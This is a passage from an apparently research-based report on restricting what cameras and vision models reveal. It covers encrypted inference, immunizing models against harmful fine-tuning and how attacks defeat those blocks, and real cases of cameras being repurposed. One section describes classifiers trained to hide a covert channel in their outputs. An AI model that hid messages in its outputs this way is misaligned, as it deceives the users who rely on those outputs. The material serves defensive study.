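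While the scene stays still, the four fixed cameras contribute the same 128 unknown numbers to every query, and each query returns five scores. The robot's owner knows the network's weights, so 26 queries give 130 equations, which could in principle be enough to solve for the cameras' vectors. Lu and colleagues did not test this attack, and rounding errors might defeat it. The parties could make it much harder by finding the highest score inside the protocol and revealing only the move, which would require a few more comparisons.

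### A key that works for one function

Functional encryption ties each decryption key to one permitted function. An authority creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a master key, which it keeps. For each permitted function f, it uses the master key to derive a decryption key. Applying this key to an encrypted image x reveals f(x) and nothing else about x. The camera could encrypt and upload every picture. The routing service could then use its key to compute the free floor without any further messages, but could not use that key to compare faces.

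However, the authority can issue another key at any time, and that key would also work on pictures the service has already stored. If management holds the master key, it can add face recognition next year and apply it to this year's recordings.

Existing schemes can also handle only very simple functions efficiently. *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* (2025) uses keys that each reveal one weighted sum of the encrypted numbers. A key that gives a weight of 1 to every pixel on the left side of the corridor and 0 to the rest reveals how bright the left side is. The authority has to count the keys it gives out, because 32 keys with independent sets of weights are enough to recover a whole vector of 32 numbers.

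*Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to functions that multiply pairs of pixel values. Its permitted function turns a 784-pixel picture into 40 weighted sums, squares them, and combines the squares into ten scores. The scores come out decrypted, so the function cannot include any more layers of this kind. An ordinary network then uses the scores to decide which digit the picture shows.

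The researchers drew 60,000 pictures of digits in two fonts and trained an attacker to infer the font from the ten scores. It was right 93.5% of the time, and 96.9% when all the pictures showed the same digit, compared with 50% for guessing. The permitted output contained much more than the digit, even though the encryption had not failed and nobody had trained the scores to reveal the font.

Reducing the output from ten numbers to four lowered the attacker's accuracy to 76.4%. Ryffel and colleagues then added adversarial training against a network trained to infer the font. The system still recognised more than 97.7% of the digits, and none of the ten standard attack methods tried afterwards inferred the font more than 58.9% of the time. This defence has the same weaknesses as adversarial training of an encoder, and the researchers say that protecting every attribute except the permitted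 one is an open problem.

The method is also slow. On a laptop-class processor, encrypting one digit image took 12.1 seconds and computing the scores took 3.0 seconds. The camera image in Lu and colleagues' system has 8,100 colour values, about ten times as many as a digit image. Encryption time grows in proportion to the number of values, so encrypting one camera image would take about two minutes.

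### Answers trained to carry a hidden message

The font leaked by accident, but a network's supplier can also train it to leak information on purpose. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) assumes that a company supplies a classifier and receives only its output. The image and every step of the calculation remain hidden from the company, for example through encryption. Encrypted computation is meant to make this situation safe.

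The simplest trick combines two classifiers. Suppose that the permitted task is to detect a smile, and that the output is

0.8 × (1 if smiling, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if male, otherwise 0)

The output is then 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Users who count anything above 0.5 as a smile always get the right answer, and the company can also read off the person's gender. But users who can inspect the network might notice that it contains two classifiers. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore trained one ordinary-looking network to do both jobs. In one version, the network learns to give more confident outputs for one group than for the other. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.75 both mean "smiling", but the company can tell from the difference which group the person is in. In another version, they trained a small decoding network together with the classifier, and the company keeps the decoder.

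On photographs from CelebA, the results were:

| Classifier | Smile detected correctly | Gender inferred from the output |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| trained to leak, releasing two raw scores | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| trained to leak, releasing one probability | 91.7% | 94.2% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right about two thirds of the time, so the ordinary classifier's output revealed almost nothing about gender. This is much better than Ryffel and colleagues' result, perhaps because their network released ten scores intended for further processing. The number of outputs seems to matter. When Malekzadeh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish three hair colours, an attacker inferred gender from its scores 75.9% of the time, although hair colour itself probably accounts for some of that.

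A buyer would find it hard to notice that a network has been trained to leak, because it detects smiles just as well as an ordinary one. Its outputs tend to be less certain, but the company can train the network to avoid this. In another experiment, the task was to estimate age and the hidden attribute was race. The uncertainty of the outputs averaged 0.48 bits for an ordinary classifier and 0.63 bits for a leaking one. Adding a penalty for uncertainty reduced the leaking classifier's average to 0.36 bits, and an attacker could still infer race with 82.0% accuracy. Buyers who train their own network to imitate the company's answers still have the problem. A copy half the size revealed gender 91.6% of the time.

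In the corridor, a contractor who supplies the action network could train it so that the four losing scores show whether a particular employee is in view. Multiparty computation would reveal this information because the scores count as part of the answer. Even the definition under which a fixed program's own output satisfies the least-privilege principle would permit this. The experiments do not show that a network can secretly encode one name out of thousands. The hidden attributes had at most five possible values, and the company had to choose the attribute before training.

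Revealing only the winning move would close most of this channel, because a hidden message would then have to change where the robot goes. The contractor could still hide a message in the choice between equally good moves, or spread it over many moves.

### The speed of encrypted vision

Lee and colleagues applied secret sharing to a complete object detector. In their example, a traffic camera detects vehicles running red lights with a network whose weights belong to a company. The camera and the company's server compute the result together, and the server sends its final shares to the camera, so the company sees neither the picture nor the answer. Each 288 by 288 pixel picture took 1.734 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.0027 seconds without encryption, and accuracy was the same. The earlier systems in their comparison needed at least 180 seconds.

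Communication is a bigger obstacle than one would expect from these times. Each picture required 151.5 megabytes of data, so processing one picture per second would use about 1.2 gigabits per second of bandwidth. The paper reports 77.5 message rounds per picture, but this is an average over batches of 32, so each batch takes about 2,480 rounds. A camera that sends one picture at a time would need roughly that many rounds for each picture. If each round takes 10 milliseconds, waiting for messages alone adds about 25 seconds.

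Homomorphic encryption avoids this exchange of messages. It lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without having the key, so the camera sends one encrypted picture and the server sends back an encrypted answer. The server has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. Errors build up with every multiplication, and the server must occasionally refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow operation called bootstrapping. Unlike a functional key, the decryption key opens the picture as well as the answer, so if the robot's owner has the key, the server must never pass on the encrypted pictures.

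Homomorphic encryption doesn't restrict which function is computed either. *Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (2025) uses it to find faces in drone images. *Peregrine* (2025) reports the first use of homomorphic encryption for a YOLO object detector, the same family of networks that Lee and colleagues used. It replaces the usual functions between layers with simple polynomials.

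Encrypted computation is still too slow for a moving robot unless the network is very small. According to *NPUFHE* (2026), classifying one 32-by-32-pixel picture with a 20-layer network took 810.7 seconds on an ordinary processor and 9.87 seconds on a specialised AI chip. A person can walk almost 14 metres in the shorter of those times. Accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports an average of 8.86 seconds per picture for a network of the same type, but only when the server processes 512 pictures together. The whole batch takes about 76 minutes, which may be acceptable for sorting an archive but is too slow for steering a robot.

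Designers can save most of this time by encrypting less. In *PRICE* (2026), the user's device processes the picture first, and the cloud performs only the final classification, on encrypted data. Accuracy was the same as without encryption, even with 1,000 possible classes. Lu and colleagues' system divides the work in the same way, and in both systems whoever controls the device has access to the unencrypted picture.

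Hasan and Vassilev's *Sarus* (2026) encrypts even less. The system combines what several companies' cameras and laser sensors detect on a road. Each company's software finds the cars and pedestrians and summarises every detection in seven numbers, including position, size and confidence. The server only has to add encrypted numbers, which Hasan and Vassilev consider fast enough for real-time use.

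The server still learns a good deal. It needs to know which numbers to add together, so it receives each object's type and grid cell unencrypted, along with the total confidence for that cell. In the paper's example of a picture 1,800 pixels wide, the cells for pedestrians are 48 pixels apart. Hasan and Vassilev also assume that no parties collude. If the server passed one company's encrypted data to the party that decrypts the combined result, that party could read it. Even without collusion, a server that used this format for the corridor would receive everyone's approximate position unencrypted with every frame, and could link those positions into traces.

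## Making a vision model hard to adapt to face recognition

Encrypting the corridor camera's output does not protect against someone who has a copy of its encoder. A developer may publish the encoder's weights, sell them to many customers or have them stolen. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the encoder on photographs of faces, much as Song and Shmatikov re-purposed their gender classifier. Researchers have therefore tried to train models that do their designated task well but are hard to adapt to a blocked one.

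Such training cannot make adaptation impossible, because an attacker can always replace the weights with random ones and start again. The realistic aim is to remove the attacker's head start. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, define this head start in two ways. If the attacker has n labelled examples, it is the gain in accuracy

A(released model, n) − A(random weights, n)

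where A is the best accuracy the attacker can reach with a fixed budget for trying out training settings. If examples are plentiful, it is the computing saved in reaching an accuracy p:

C(random weights, p) − C(released model, p)

If both are zero or negative, the released model is of no use to the attacker.

### Training a model to fail on other images

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train a classifier to work on one kind of image (the permitted domain) and fail on another (the blocked domain). At each step, the training program puts images of both kinds through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce

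L_permitted − min(1, 0.1 · L_blocked · D)

The first term is the error on permitted images. L_blocked is the error on blocked images, and D measures how far apart the encoder's representations of permitted and blocked images are. Training rewards mistakes on blocked images, and the cap of 1 keeps this reward from outweighing the permitted task. Without D, the network could learn to fail on blocked images through its last layer alone, which an attacker could easily retrain.

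In one test, the permitted images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the blocked ones were the same kind of digits on plain backgrounds. Accuracy on the plain digits fell from 97.0% to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the permitted ones fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. A second version needs no blocked images because it generates altered copies of the permitted ones and treats these as blocked. It cut accuracy on the plain digits to 14.7%.

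That version might appeal to a designer who can't list every misuse, but it could make the robot less reliable. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes evidence that models trained this way do much worse on slightly altered permitted images. New lighting in the corridor could cause a similar drop in performance.

The method also separates kinds of images, but the corridor camera needs a method that separates tasks. An image the robot uses to detect a blocked path may also show Maria's face, so it would belong to both domains.

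### Simulating the attack during training

Henderson and colleagues' method can separate two tasks that use the same data. It repeats these steps:

1. Copy the encoder and fine-tune the copy on the blocked task for K steps, as an attacker would.
2. After each step, measure the copy's error on new examples of the blocked task.
3. Adjust the original encoder so that these errors rise and its own error on the permitted task falls.
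4. Improve the simulated attacker's starting point and learning rate (the size of its adjustments), so that the next attack is stronger.

If θ stands for the original weights and θ_k for the copy's weights after k steps, the third step reduces

L_permitted(θ) − (1/K) Σ_k L_blocked(θ_k)

With K = 0, this is essentially the adversarial training of Edwards and Storkey, in which the opponent reads the encoder's output but never changes the encoder.

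The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a small language model, using professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying the person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. They then fine-tuned the resulting model for up to 1,000 steps, trying 50 combinations of settings. A model trained against only 16 simulated fine-tuning steps was no better than random weights as a starting point for learning gender. Ordinary adversarial training gave no protection against fine-tuning.

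With the original biographies, a network with random weights learned to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from just ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage that blocking could remove. To make the effect of blocking measurable, the researchers made the task harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" or "their".

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to images in *SOPHON*. They started with a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, and blocked its adaptation to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each simulated attack lasted 50 steps, with varying learning rates and amounts of data per step. They then gave an attacker half of the CIFAR-10 training images and 20 passes through them, and let the attacker adjust all the weights.

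| Attacker's starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Head start over random weights |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 62.7% | – |
| ordinary pretrained model | 84.8% | 22.1 points |
| non-transferable learning | 84.4% | 21.7 points |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | −47.5 points |

Non-transferable learning gave almost no protection because its training does not account for fine-tuning. SOPHON left the attacker with far worse results than training from scratch, but it also lowered accuracy on the permitted task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

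But these figures come from an attacker who used only one optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. When Deng and colleagues switched to other common optimisers and trained for 50 passes, two of them reached 75.6% and 78.8%, which was 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, at about ten times the effort. One of the two was Adam, which the simulated attacker had also used. Fifty passes amount to about 12,500 steps, so resisting 50 simulated steps did not ensure resistance to an attacker who trained for much longer.

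### Slowing down gradient descent

Instead of simulating attacks, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, change the shape of the blocked task's loss. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose an attacker has two weights to learn, and the loss is

L = ½ (100 w₁² + w₂²)

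The best value of both weights is 0. The loss curves 100 times as sharply along w₁ as along w₂, so its condition number is 100. With step size η, each step multiplies w₁ by (1 − 100η) and w₂ by (1 − η). If η is above 0.02, w₁ overshoots by more each time and training fails. At η = 0.01, w₁ reaches 0 in one step, but w₂ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. With the step size set the same way, w₂ would need 44 steps at a condition number of 10 and 4,603 at 1,000.

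An encoder can create such a loss by rescaling its features. If the attacker's prediction is a weighted sum of features, making one feature ten times as large makes the loss curve 100 times as sharply along that feature's weight. Zheng and colleagues train the encoder to minimise

R_ill(blocked) + R_well(permitted) + L_permitted

where R_ill is small when the blocked task's condition number is high, and R_well is small when the permitted task's condition number is low.

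The tests used two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The blocked tasks were identifying the model of a car and the country where a photograph was taken. The attacker left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output.

| Network and blocked task | Increase in blocked task's condition number | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
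| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 times | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 times | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 times | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 times | 81.8% | 83.2% |

The number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, so even the largest increase would make the attacker's training only about 20 times as long. Training a linear classifier takes little compute, and few attackers would give up if it took 20 minutes instead of one.

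An attacker may not need those steps at all. For a linear predictor with squared error, the best weights are

w = (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀY

where the rows of F are the encoder's vectors and those of Y are the correct answers. A computer can solve this directly for a few hundred features, and a high condition number matters only if it is extreme enough to cause rounding errors. The identity information is still in the features, on an inconvenient scale.

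In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, the curvature depends on FᵀF, which is computed from the images' features and not their labels. If steering and identification use the same pictures, both tasks therefore have the same condition number, and no encoder can raise it for identification while lowering it for steering. The method could hinder an attacker who trains on close-up portraits, which differ from views from the ceiling, but not one who has labelled pictures from the corridor.

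Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning. In the example above, if w₂ starts at 0, a single step completes the learning. They therefore also flatten the blocked task's loss around the released weights, so that an attacker's first steps achieve little. They report that this robustly defends large language models against harmful fine-tuning.

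### How well the blocks hold up

Hong and colleagues tested five methods, including non-transferable learning and SOPHON, with CIFAR-10 as the permitted domain and STL-10, a similar collection, as the blocked one. The attacker had 10% of the training images. When the attacker fine-tuned on labelled blocked images, the best of four simple strategies raised accuracy on the blocked domain to between 53% and 73% for three of the methods. The other two reached 38% and 16%, but the attack also ruined those models' accuracy on permitted images. Blocked-domain accuracy rose the most for SOPHON, from 24.8% to 72.9%, although it was the only one of the five designed to resist this attack.

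Another attack used only permitted images. It made small changes to them and trained the model to give the same answers as before, which raised accuracy on the blocked domain to between 44% and 64%. A model with no block scored 65.7%. However, both domains had the same ten classes, so the model had already been trained on the categories the attacker wanted. An attacker would still need photographs with names to identify the staff.

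Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, reported similar failures for four immunisation methods, on image generation and image classification. They changed the attack's data, fine-tuning method or starting weights, one at a time. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the model relearned the blocked ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. They concluded that existing methods are too closely fitted to the attack their designers had in mind.

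A better simulation might fix that, but methods that only slow learning down also have a proven limit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a method that provably slows training when nobody tries to bypass it. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast learning by enlarging the model, and that the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. In the two-weight example, the attacker could make the curvatures equal again by adding a layer that divides the first feature by ten.

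### Tests on faces

None of these experiments tried to block face recognition or person re-identification. Deng and colleagues used two collections of face photographs, but only to stop an image generator from learning to produce faces. They suggest that a version of their method could stop a model from inferring race from a face while leaving gender classification intact, which is closer to what a camera needs.

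The closest tests for face recognition come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has already learned. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes removing one person's identity from a face recogniser. After a little further training, a model treated with one strong existing method again relied on that person's eyes, nose and mouth. A model treated with the paper's own method, Spotter, resisted this better. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some models that no longer name a person when asked can still recognise them in other kinds of test. Both studies concern forgetting particular people, but blocking face recognition also requires that the model be unable to learn people it has never seen.

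A block would have to stop kinds of adaptation that already exist. According to *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, simple fine-tuning of networks trained on ImageNet has produced person re-identification systems that come close to the best results even when people change their clothes. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted DINOv2 and CLIP to face identification with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains small additions to a model while leaving its original weights unchanged. Henderson and colleagues did not test their block against such additions.

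### The attacker can use a different model

Making one encoder hard to adapt to face recognition matters little, because an attacker can easily get a face recogniser elsewhere. For example, *Beyond Humans* (2026), a study of recognising animals by their faces, used FaceNet, which has a reported accuracy of 99.05% after training on about 450,000 pictures and 99.65% after training on 3.3 million.

An attacker who wants to train a new recogniser loses little by starting from scratch. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that general-purpose models help considerably when face pictures are scarce, but show no clear advantage with large training sets, which are not difficult to obtain. With a large set, the head start from a general-purpose model is therefore close to zero even before anyone tries to block face recognition, as it was for gender in the unaltered biographies.

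An encoder may give an attacker a larger head start when the camera is unusual. Standard face recognisers fail on the strange colours that Zhu and colleagues' camera settings produce, and few labelled pictures with those colours exist. An encoder that is hard to adapt to face recognition might then leave the attacker without a useful starting point, unless the attacker can apply the same colours to public photographs.

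A block could also matter if the camera's processor has room for only one model and cannot send images elsewhere. If an intruder replaced the encoder with a face recogniser, the robot's routes would stop working and somebody would notice. To stay hidden, the intruder needs one encoder that does both jobs, and the easiest way to get one is to add a small face classifier to the existing encoder. A block makes this harder, although the intruder could still train such an encoder on another computer and install it.

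### An attacker who has only the vectors

The routing service has no images, so neither FaceNet nor a fine-tuned copy of the encoder helps it interpret its stored vectors. It has to train a new classifier on the unchanged vectors, which is called probing. A block that fine-tuning can defeat could therefore still protect stored vectors.

*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces EncoderLock, a method for making a vision model hard to adapt to a blocked set of images. It changes only the weights that matter for the blocked images but little for the permitted ones, on average less than 0.08% of all weights in the digit experiments. It then trains new classifiers on the altered features, as an attacker would, and repeats the weight changes to make those classifiers fail.

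In one test, the permitted task was recognising the objects in ImageNette, and the blocked task was telling types of military vehicle apart. Probing accuracy on the vehicles fell from 60.55% to 11.48%, and accuracy on the permitted task fell from 96.59% to 94.17%. The method cut probing accuracy on the vehicles to 18.34% when given unlabelled pictures of them, and to 23.69% when given only a written description, from which other AI models generated pictures. The block also made the encoder considerably worse at distinguishing weapons, a related subject.

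EncoderLock works less well when the permitted and blocked images are alike. An encoder for handwritten digits reached only 1.19% accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 kinds of object, but 32.04% on a collection of handwritten letters and digits. An encoder for computer-generated digits still reached 41.42% on photographed house numbers, down from 90.40%. The corridor is probably closer to these harder cases, because the encoder must keep the features that show where a person is while removing those that identify them.

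## How installed cameras gain new uses

Operators with clear images rarely need to adapt an encoder to give a camera a new use. In recent cases, someone switched on a built-in function, sent out a software update, reused stored images or let more people search the records.

### A function that is already built in

Suppliers market many new CCTV cameras as able to detect weapons, trespass or aggression, and often build in face recognition. The buyer chooses which functions to switch on. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Times*, reports that in the north of England, Preston council has enabled face recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside council on 193, both without consulting the public first.

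In North Tyneside, the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the authorities are looking for. The council adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Suppose the watchlist has 100 people, each camera captures 1,000 faces a day and the false-accept rate is one in a million. The 193 cameras would then make 19.3 million comparisons a day and raise about 19 false alarms.

Preston told Liberty Investigates that only one of its cameras has a watchlist. That camera is in an advice centre that helps residents with benefits and other problems, and its watchlist covers people banned from the town hall. Since face recognition is already enabled on the other 129 cameras, extending the watchlist to them would probably require only a change of settings. Lancashire Police officers can also view the council's live video during an investigation.

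Other councils own cameras with face recognition but have not used it. If they switch it on, nobody in the street will see any difference. Asking a council may not reveal whether it uses face recognition. Three told the website Comparitech that they did, and later told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

North Tyneside council announced its cameras in March 2026 and may have run face recognition on them from the first day, so their use may never have changed. The councils that have left the function off are a better example of how easily a camera's use can change.

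Both councils say the technology helps them deal with crime and anti-social behaviour, and North Tyneside also uses its cameras to search for vulnerable people. Finding a missing person in a crowd requires identifying them, so a camera that hides faces could not do it. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has called face recognition the "biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects that the technology makes mistakes. In August 2026, a Sainsbury's supermarket in London suspended its face recognition system after a man was falsely accused of shoplifting.

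### A face recogniser in a phone app

Meta's smart glasses have a camera in the frame and connect to an app on the wearer's phone. People bought them to take photographs, listen to music or translate speech. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the app contained an unfinished face recognition system, which Meta called NameTag. Meta had not activated it, but people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times.

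According to the report summarised in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), Meta had added three models to the app as early as January. One finds faces in a picture, another crops them, and the third turns each face into a vector that the app can compare with vectors stored on the phone. The app would alert the wearer when it recognised someone, and would crop and store unrecognised faces for later processing.

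Meta removed nearly all of this code on 5 June, the day after the report. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* notes that a few fragments remained, including an inactive link for opening a recognised person's profile.

The people the glasses could identify would depend mainly on the gallery, the set of known faces they search. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), Meta's engineers reportedly considered one version that would recognise only the wearer's connections on Meta's services and another that would recognise anyone with a public account. At a false-accept rate of one in a million, searching 100 million accounts would return about 100 wrong matches for every face, so the second version would need a much stricter threshold or extra clues, such as the wearer's location.

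Switching versions might not require new recognition software. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* cites WIRED's finding that Meta had set up the phone's database of faces to receive updates from the company. Meta can therefore decide whom the glasses recognise by updating the database.

Meta said it was only exploring such features, had released nothing to consumers and was not building a central database of faces. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". People could not yet use such a feature, but the three models were already on their phones.

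In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was considering face identification. According to Social Media Today, he described a narrower design in which the glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met and chosen to remember, with their data encrypted on the device. He said that blind people's top request is to know who is in the room with them. A veterans' group that works with people who have had brain injuries had made a similar request.

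Other people have asked for this too. In *Feature request to Meta*, a post on Meta's user forum, howard.volpe described how people with low vision can struggle to recognise their friends, and asked for a tool to help with that rather than general face recognition. Bosworth's design would largely meet this request, though it might need to keep a stranger's face briefly so that the wearer could add a name after a conversation. Meta declined to tell WIRED how long the app would keep the faces of people it did not recognise, or whether it would ever send those faces to Meta's servers.

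Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, doubts that Meta's main motive for face recognition in its glasses was to help blind people. She cites an internal memo in which Meta planned to offer the feature first to people at a conference for the blind, and to release it more widely when its likely critics were busy with other concerns. She also notes that some blind people already use other tools with face recognition. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, asked federal and state regulators to stop the plan. EPIC (2026) warned that wearers could identify people at protests, clinics and places of worship.

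The feature was still unreleased in September, when two parents and their children sued Meta. They allege that the company used children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag and train image generators. Meta says the lawsuit is without merit and misrepresents its work.

### Going back to stored pictures

Pictures from the same glasses have already served another purpose. A wearer can share a picture with Meta's AI assistant and ask a question about it. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that contractors may then review the picture to improve the product, after Meta filters out identifying information. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit earlier in 2026 alleged that workers in Kenya had seen people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. Other people in the picture may not have agreed to such reviews, even if the wearer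 did.

Meta is also reportedly testing glasses that take a photograph every few seconds and let the wearer ask later about what they saw. According to the *Financial Times*, Meta would not store the raw footage, and the wearer could not access it. Deleting the footage would stop contractors from watching it, but the glasses would still have to keep some other record. If wearers can ask almost anything about their day, that record may have to be detailed enough to show whom they met.

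San Diego's streetlights are an older example of reuse. Starting in 2017, the city fitted more than 3,000 of them with cameras and other sensors to count vehicles and pedestrians and find free parking spaces. Each unit computed its counts locally and exported them, but it also kept the video for five days before overwriting it. In 2018, the police began retrieving this video for criminal investigations, and many residents did not find out until the following year. The police argued that the video helped them solve serious crimes and that they looked at it only after an incident.

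The mayor ordered the cameras turned off in September 2020, after public protest. In 2023, the city council approved a new network of 500 streetlight cameras, with licence-plate readers, for the police. Criminal investigation was a stated purpose of the new cameras from the start, whereas it had become a purpose of the first ones after they were installed.

### More people searching the same records

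A licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates, and stores each plate with the time and place. US police forces use these readers to find stolen cars and wanted people. Flock Safety, a large supplier, hosts the records and lets each force open its own to searches by others. Sharing helps the police follow a stolen car from one town to the next, but it can also give a town's cameras a new use when an officer elsewhere enters a different reason for a search.

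In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who'd had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the communities that installed them had probably not expected this kind of search.

Networks of licence-plate cameras have grown, and they record more than plates. Miller (2026), in *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, describes residents' and activists' concerns about privacy and security. Police can search Flock's records for a vehicle's make, colour or roof rack, which helps when a witness did not see the plate. They can also search for every vehicle of a certain kind, including those whose owners are not suspected of anything.

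*Cities have power over surveillance technology. They should use it* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a former police chief who argues that local governments can prevent plate readers from tracking and targeting residents, and should start by tracing the money.

Plate records reveal a person's movements more directly than anonymous dots on a floor plan, because the plate links sightings of the same vehicle and the police can look up its registered owner.

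### Which restriction would have prevented the change

Three of the five changes, face recognition on council cameras, NameTag, and police use of San Diego's streetlight cameras, depended on the operator's control of raw images. The other two involved license plate records and pictures shared with Meta's assistant. In those cases, identifying records or clear images had already left the device.

| New use | Optics | Features | Export | Encryption | Weights |
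|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| council face recognition | yes, but the video could no longer show who committed an offence | no | no | no | no |
| NameTag | yes, but the glasses could no longer take normal photographs | no | no | no | no |
| contractors viewing shared pictures | yes, at the same cost | no | yes, if the glasses sent no pictures | yes, but too slow | no |
| police use of San Diego streetlights | yes, at little cost | no | no | no | no |
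| nationwide plate searches | no, the camera has to read plates | no | yes, if cameras sent only matches | partly | no |

San Diego had already limited its streetlights' routine exports to counts, but the police could still get the video because it remained in the units. Optics that never formed a recognisable image would have prevented this new use, probably with little loss to the city's counts. Klotz and Nayar's simulated camera counted people in a room with two freeform pixels, although counting cars in a busy street could need more.

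With such optics, the city could still have installed ordinary cameras later, but it would have had to buy and mount them, and probably ask the council for the money, as it did in 2023. Retrieving video from an installed camera requires none of these steps.

For the council cameras and the glasses, optical restriction would also remove uses that people want. A council that needs evidence of vandalism wants to see who did it, and people who buy glasses to take holiday photographs don't want every face blurred. If the council gave up every use except detecting trespass, it could use a low-resolution sensor. Meta's spokesperson said the company's Aria research glasses can help people without taking photographs and videos as ordinary cameras do, so some of the assistant's functions may not need clear pictures either.

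An export restriction is ineffective against NameTag because Meta controls the software on both the glasses and the phone. If the glasses sent the phone only a map or a censored vector, the three face models would have no faces to work on, but another update could make the glasses send pictures again. Storing everything on the phone protects people from anyone who breaks into Meta's servers, but it does not protect strangers from the person wearing the glasses.

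A plate reader could store the list of wanted plates and report only matches. If 10,000 vehicles pass in a day and five are on the list, the camera would send out five records, and officers could not search remotely for the other 9,995. If someone later reported a robbery, the police could not find out which cars had been nearby unless those cars were already on the list.

Encryption could limit who sees the history without deleting it. In a multiparty protocol, one police force could search another's records for a single plate and learn only where that plate had appeared. The Texas search would still have succeeded, because it was for one vehicle. The force that owned the cameras could have blocked it only by refusing to take part, which would require checking the reason for each search.

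Restricting features or weights would not have prevented any of the five changes, because the cameras' operators did not extract identity from a navigation vector or adapt a general-purpose encoder. Meta shipped models made for faces, the councils' cameras came with face recognition built in, and Meta's contractors and San Diego's police looked directly at the pictures.

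## Holding the operator to one purpose

An operator who controls a camera's software and raw images can undo most of the camera's built-in restrictions. Holding the operator to one purpose therefore requires something outside the operator's control, such as a chip that only its manufacturer can reprogram or an enforced law.

### Applications that never receive the picture

*PerceptFence* (2026) points out that phone permissions control which apps may use the camera, but not what happens to the pictures afterwards. A permission layer is software between the camera and the apps that passes on only what each app needs.

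Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov, in *A Scanner Darkly*, built an early example called Darkly for OpenCV, a widely used library of image-processing functions. An app that asks for a picture receives only an opaque reference, which it can hand to OpenCV's functions but cannot open. A robot dog that chases a ball would work like this:

1. The app asks for a frame and receives a reference to it.
2. It passes the reference to a function that keeps only pixels of the ball's colour, and receives a reference to the result.
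3. It asks where those pixels are. Darkly makes the answer less precise and releases it.
4. The app steers the dog towards that position.

In the third step, the horizontal position is

x̄ = Σ x · B(x, y) / Σ B(x, y)

where B is 1 for pixels of the ball's colour and 0 for all others. The app learns where the ball is without receiving a single pixel. Of the 20 applications that Jana and colleagues tested, 18 ran on Darkly without any changes, and most worked as well as before.

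Some apps have to run their own code on the pixels. Darkly runs this code in isolation, without access to the network or even the time, and lets each run return a single 32-bit value. That is too little to export a picture, but 14 bits are enough to number 10,000 employees, so an app could run a face recogniser inside Darkly and return a staff number. The researchers acknowledge that even a rough sketch of a scene can reveal gestures or who is standing close to whom, and they doubt that anyone can remove this risk completely.

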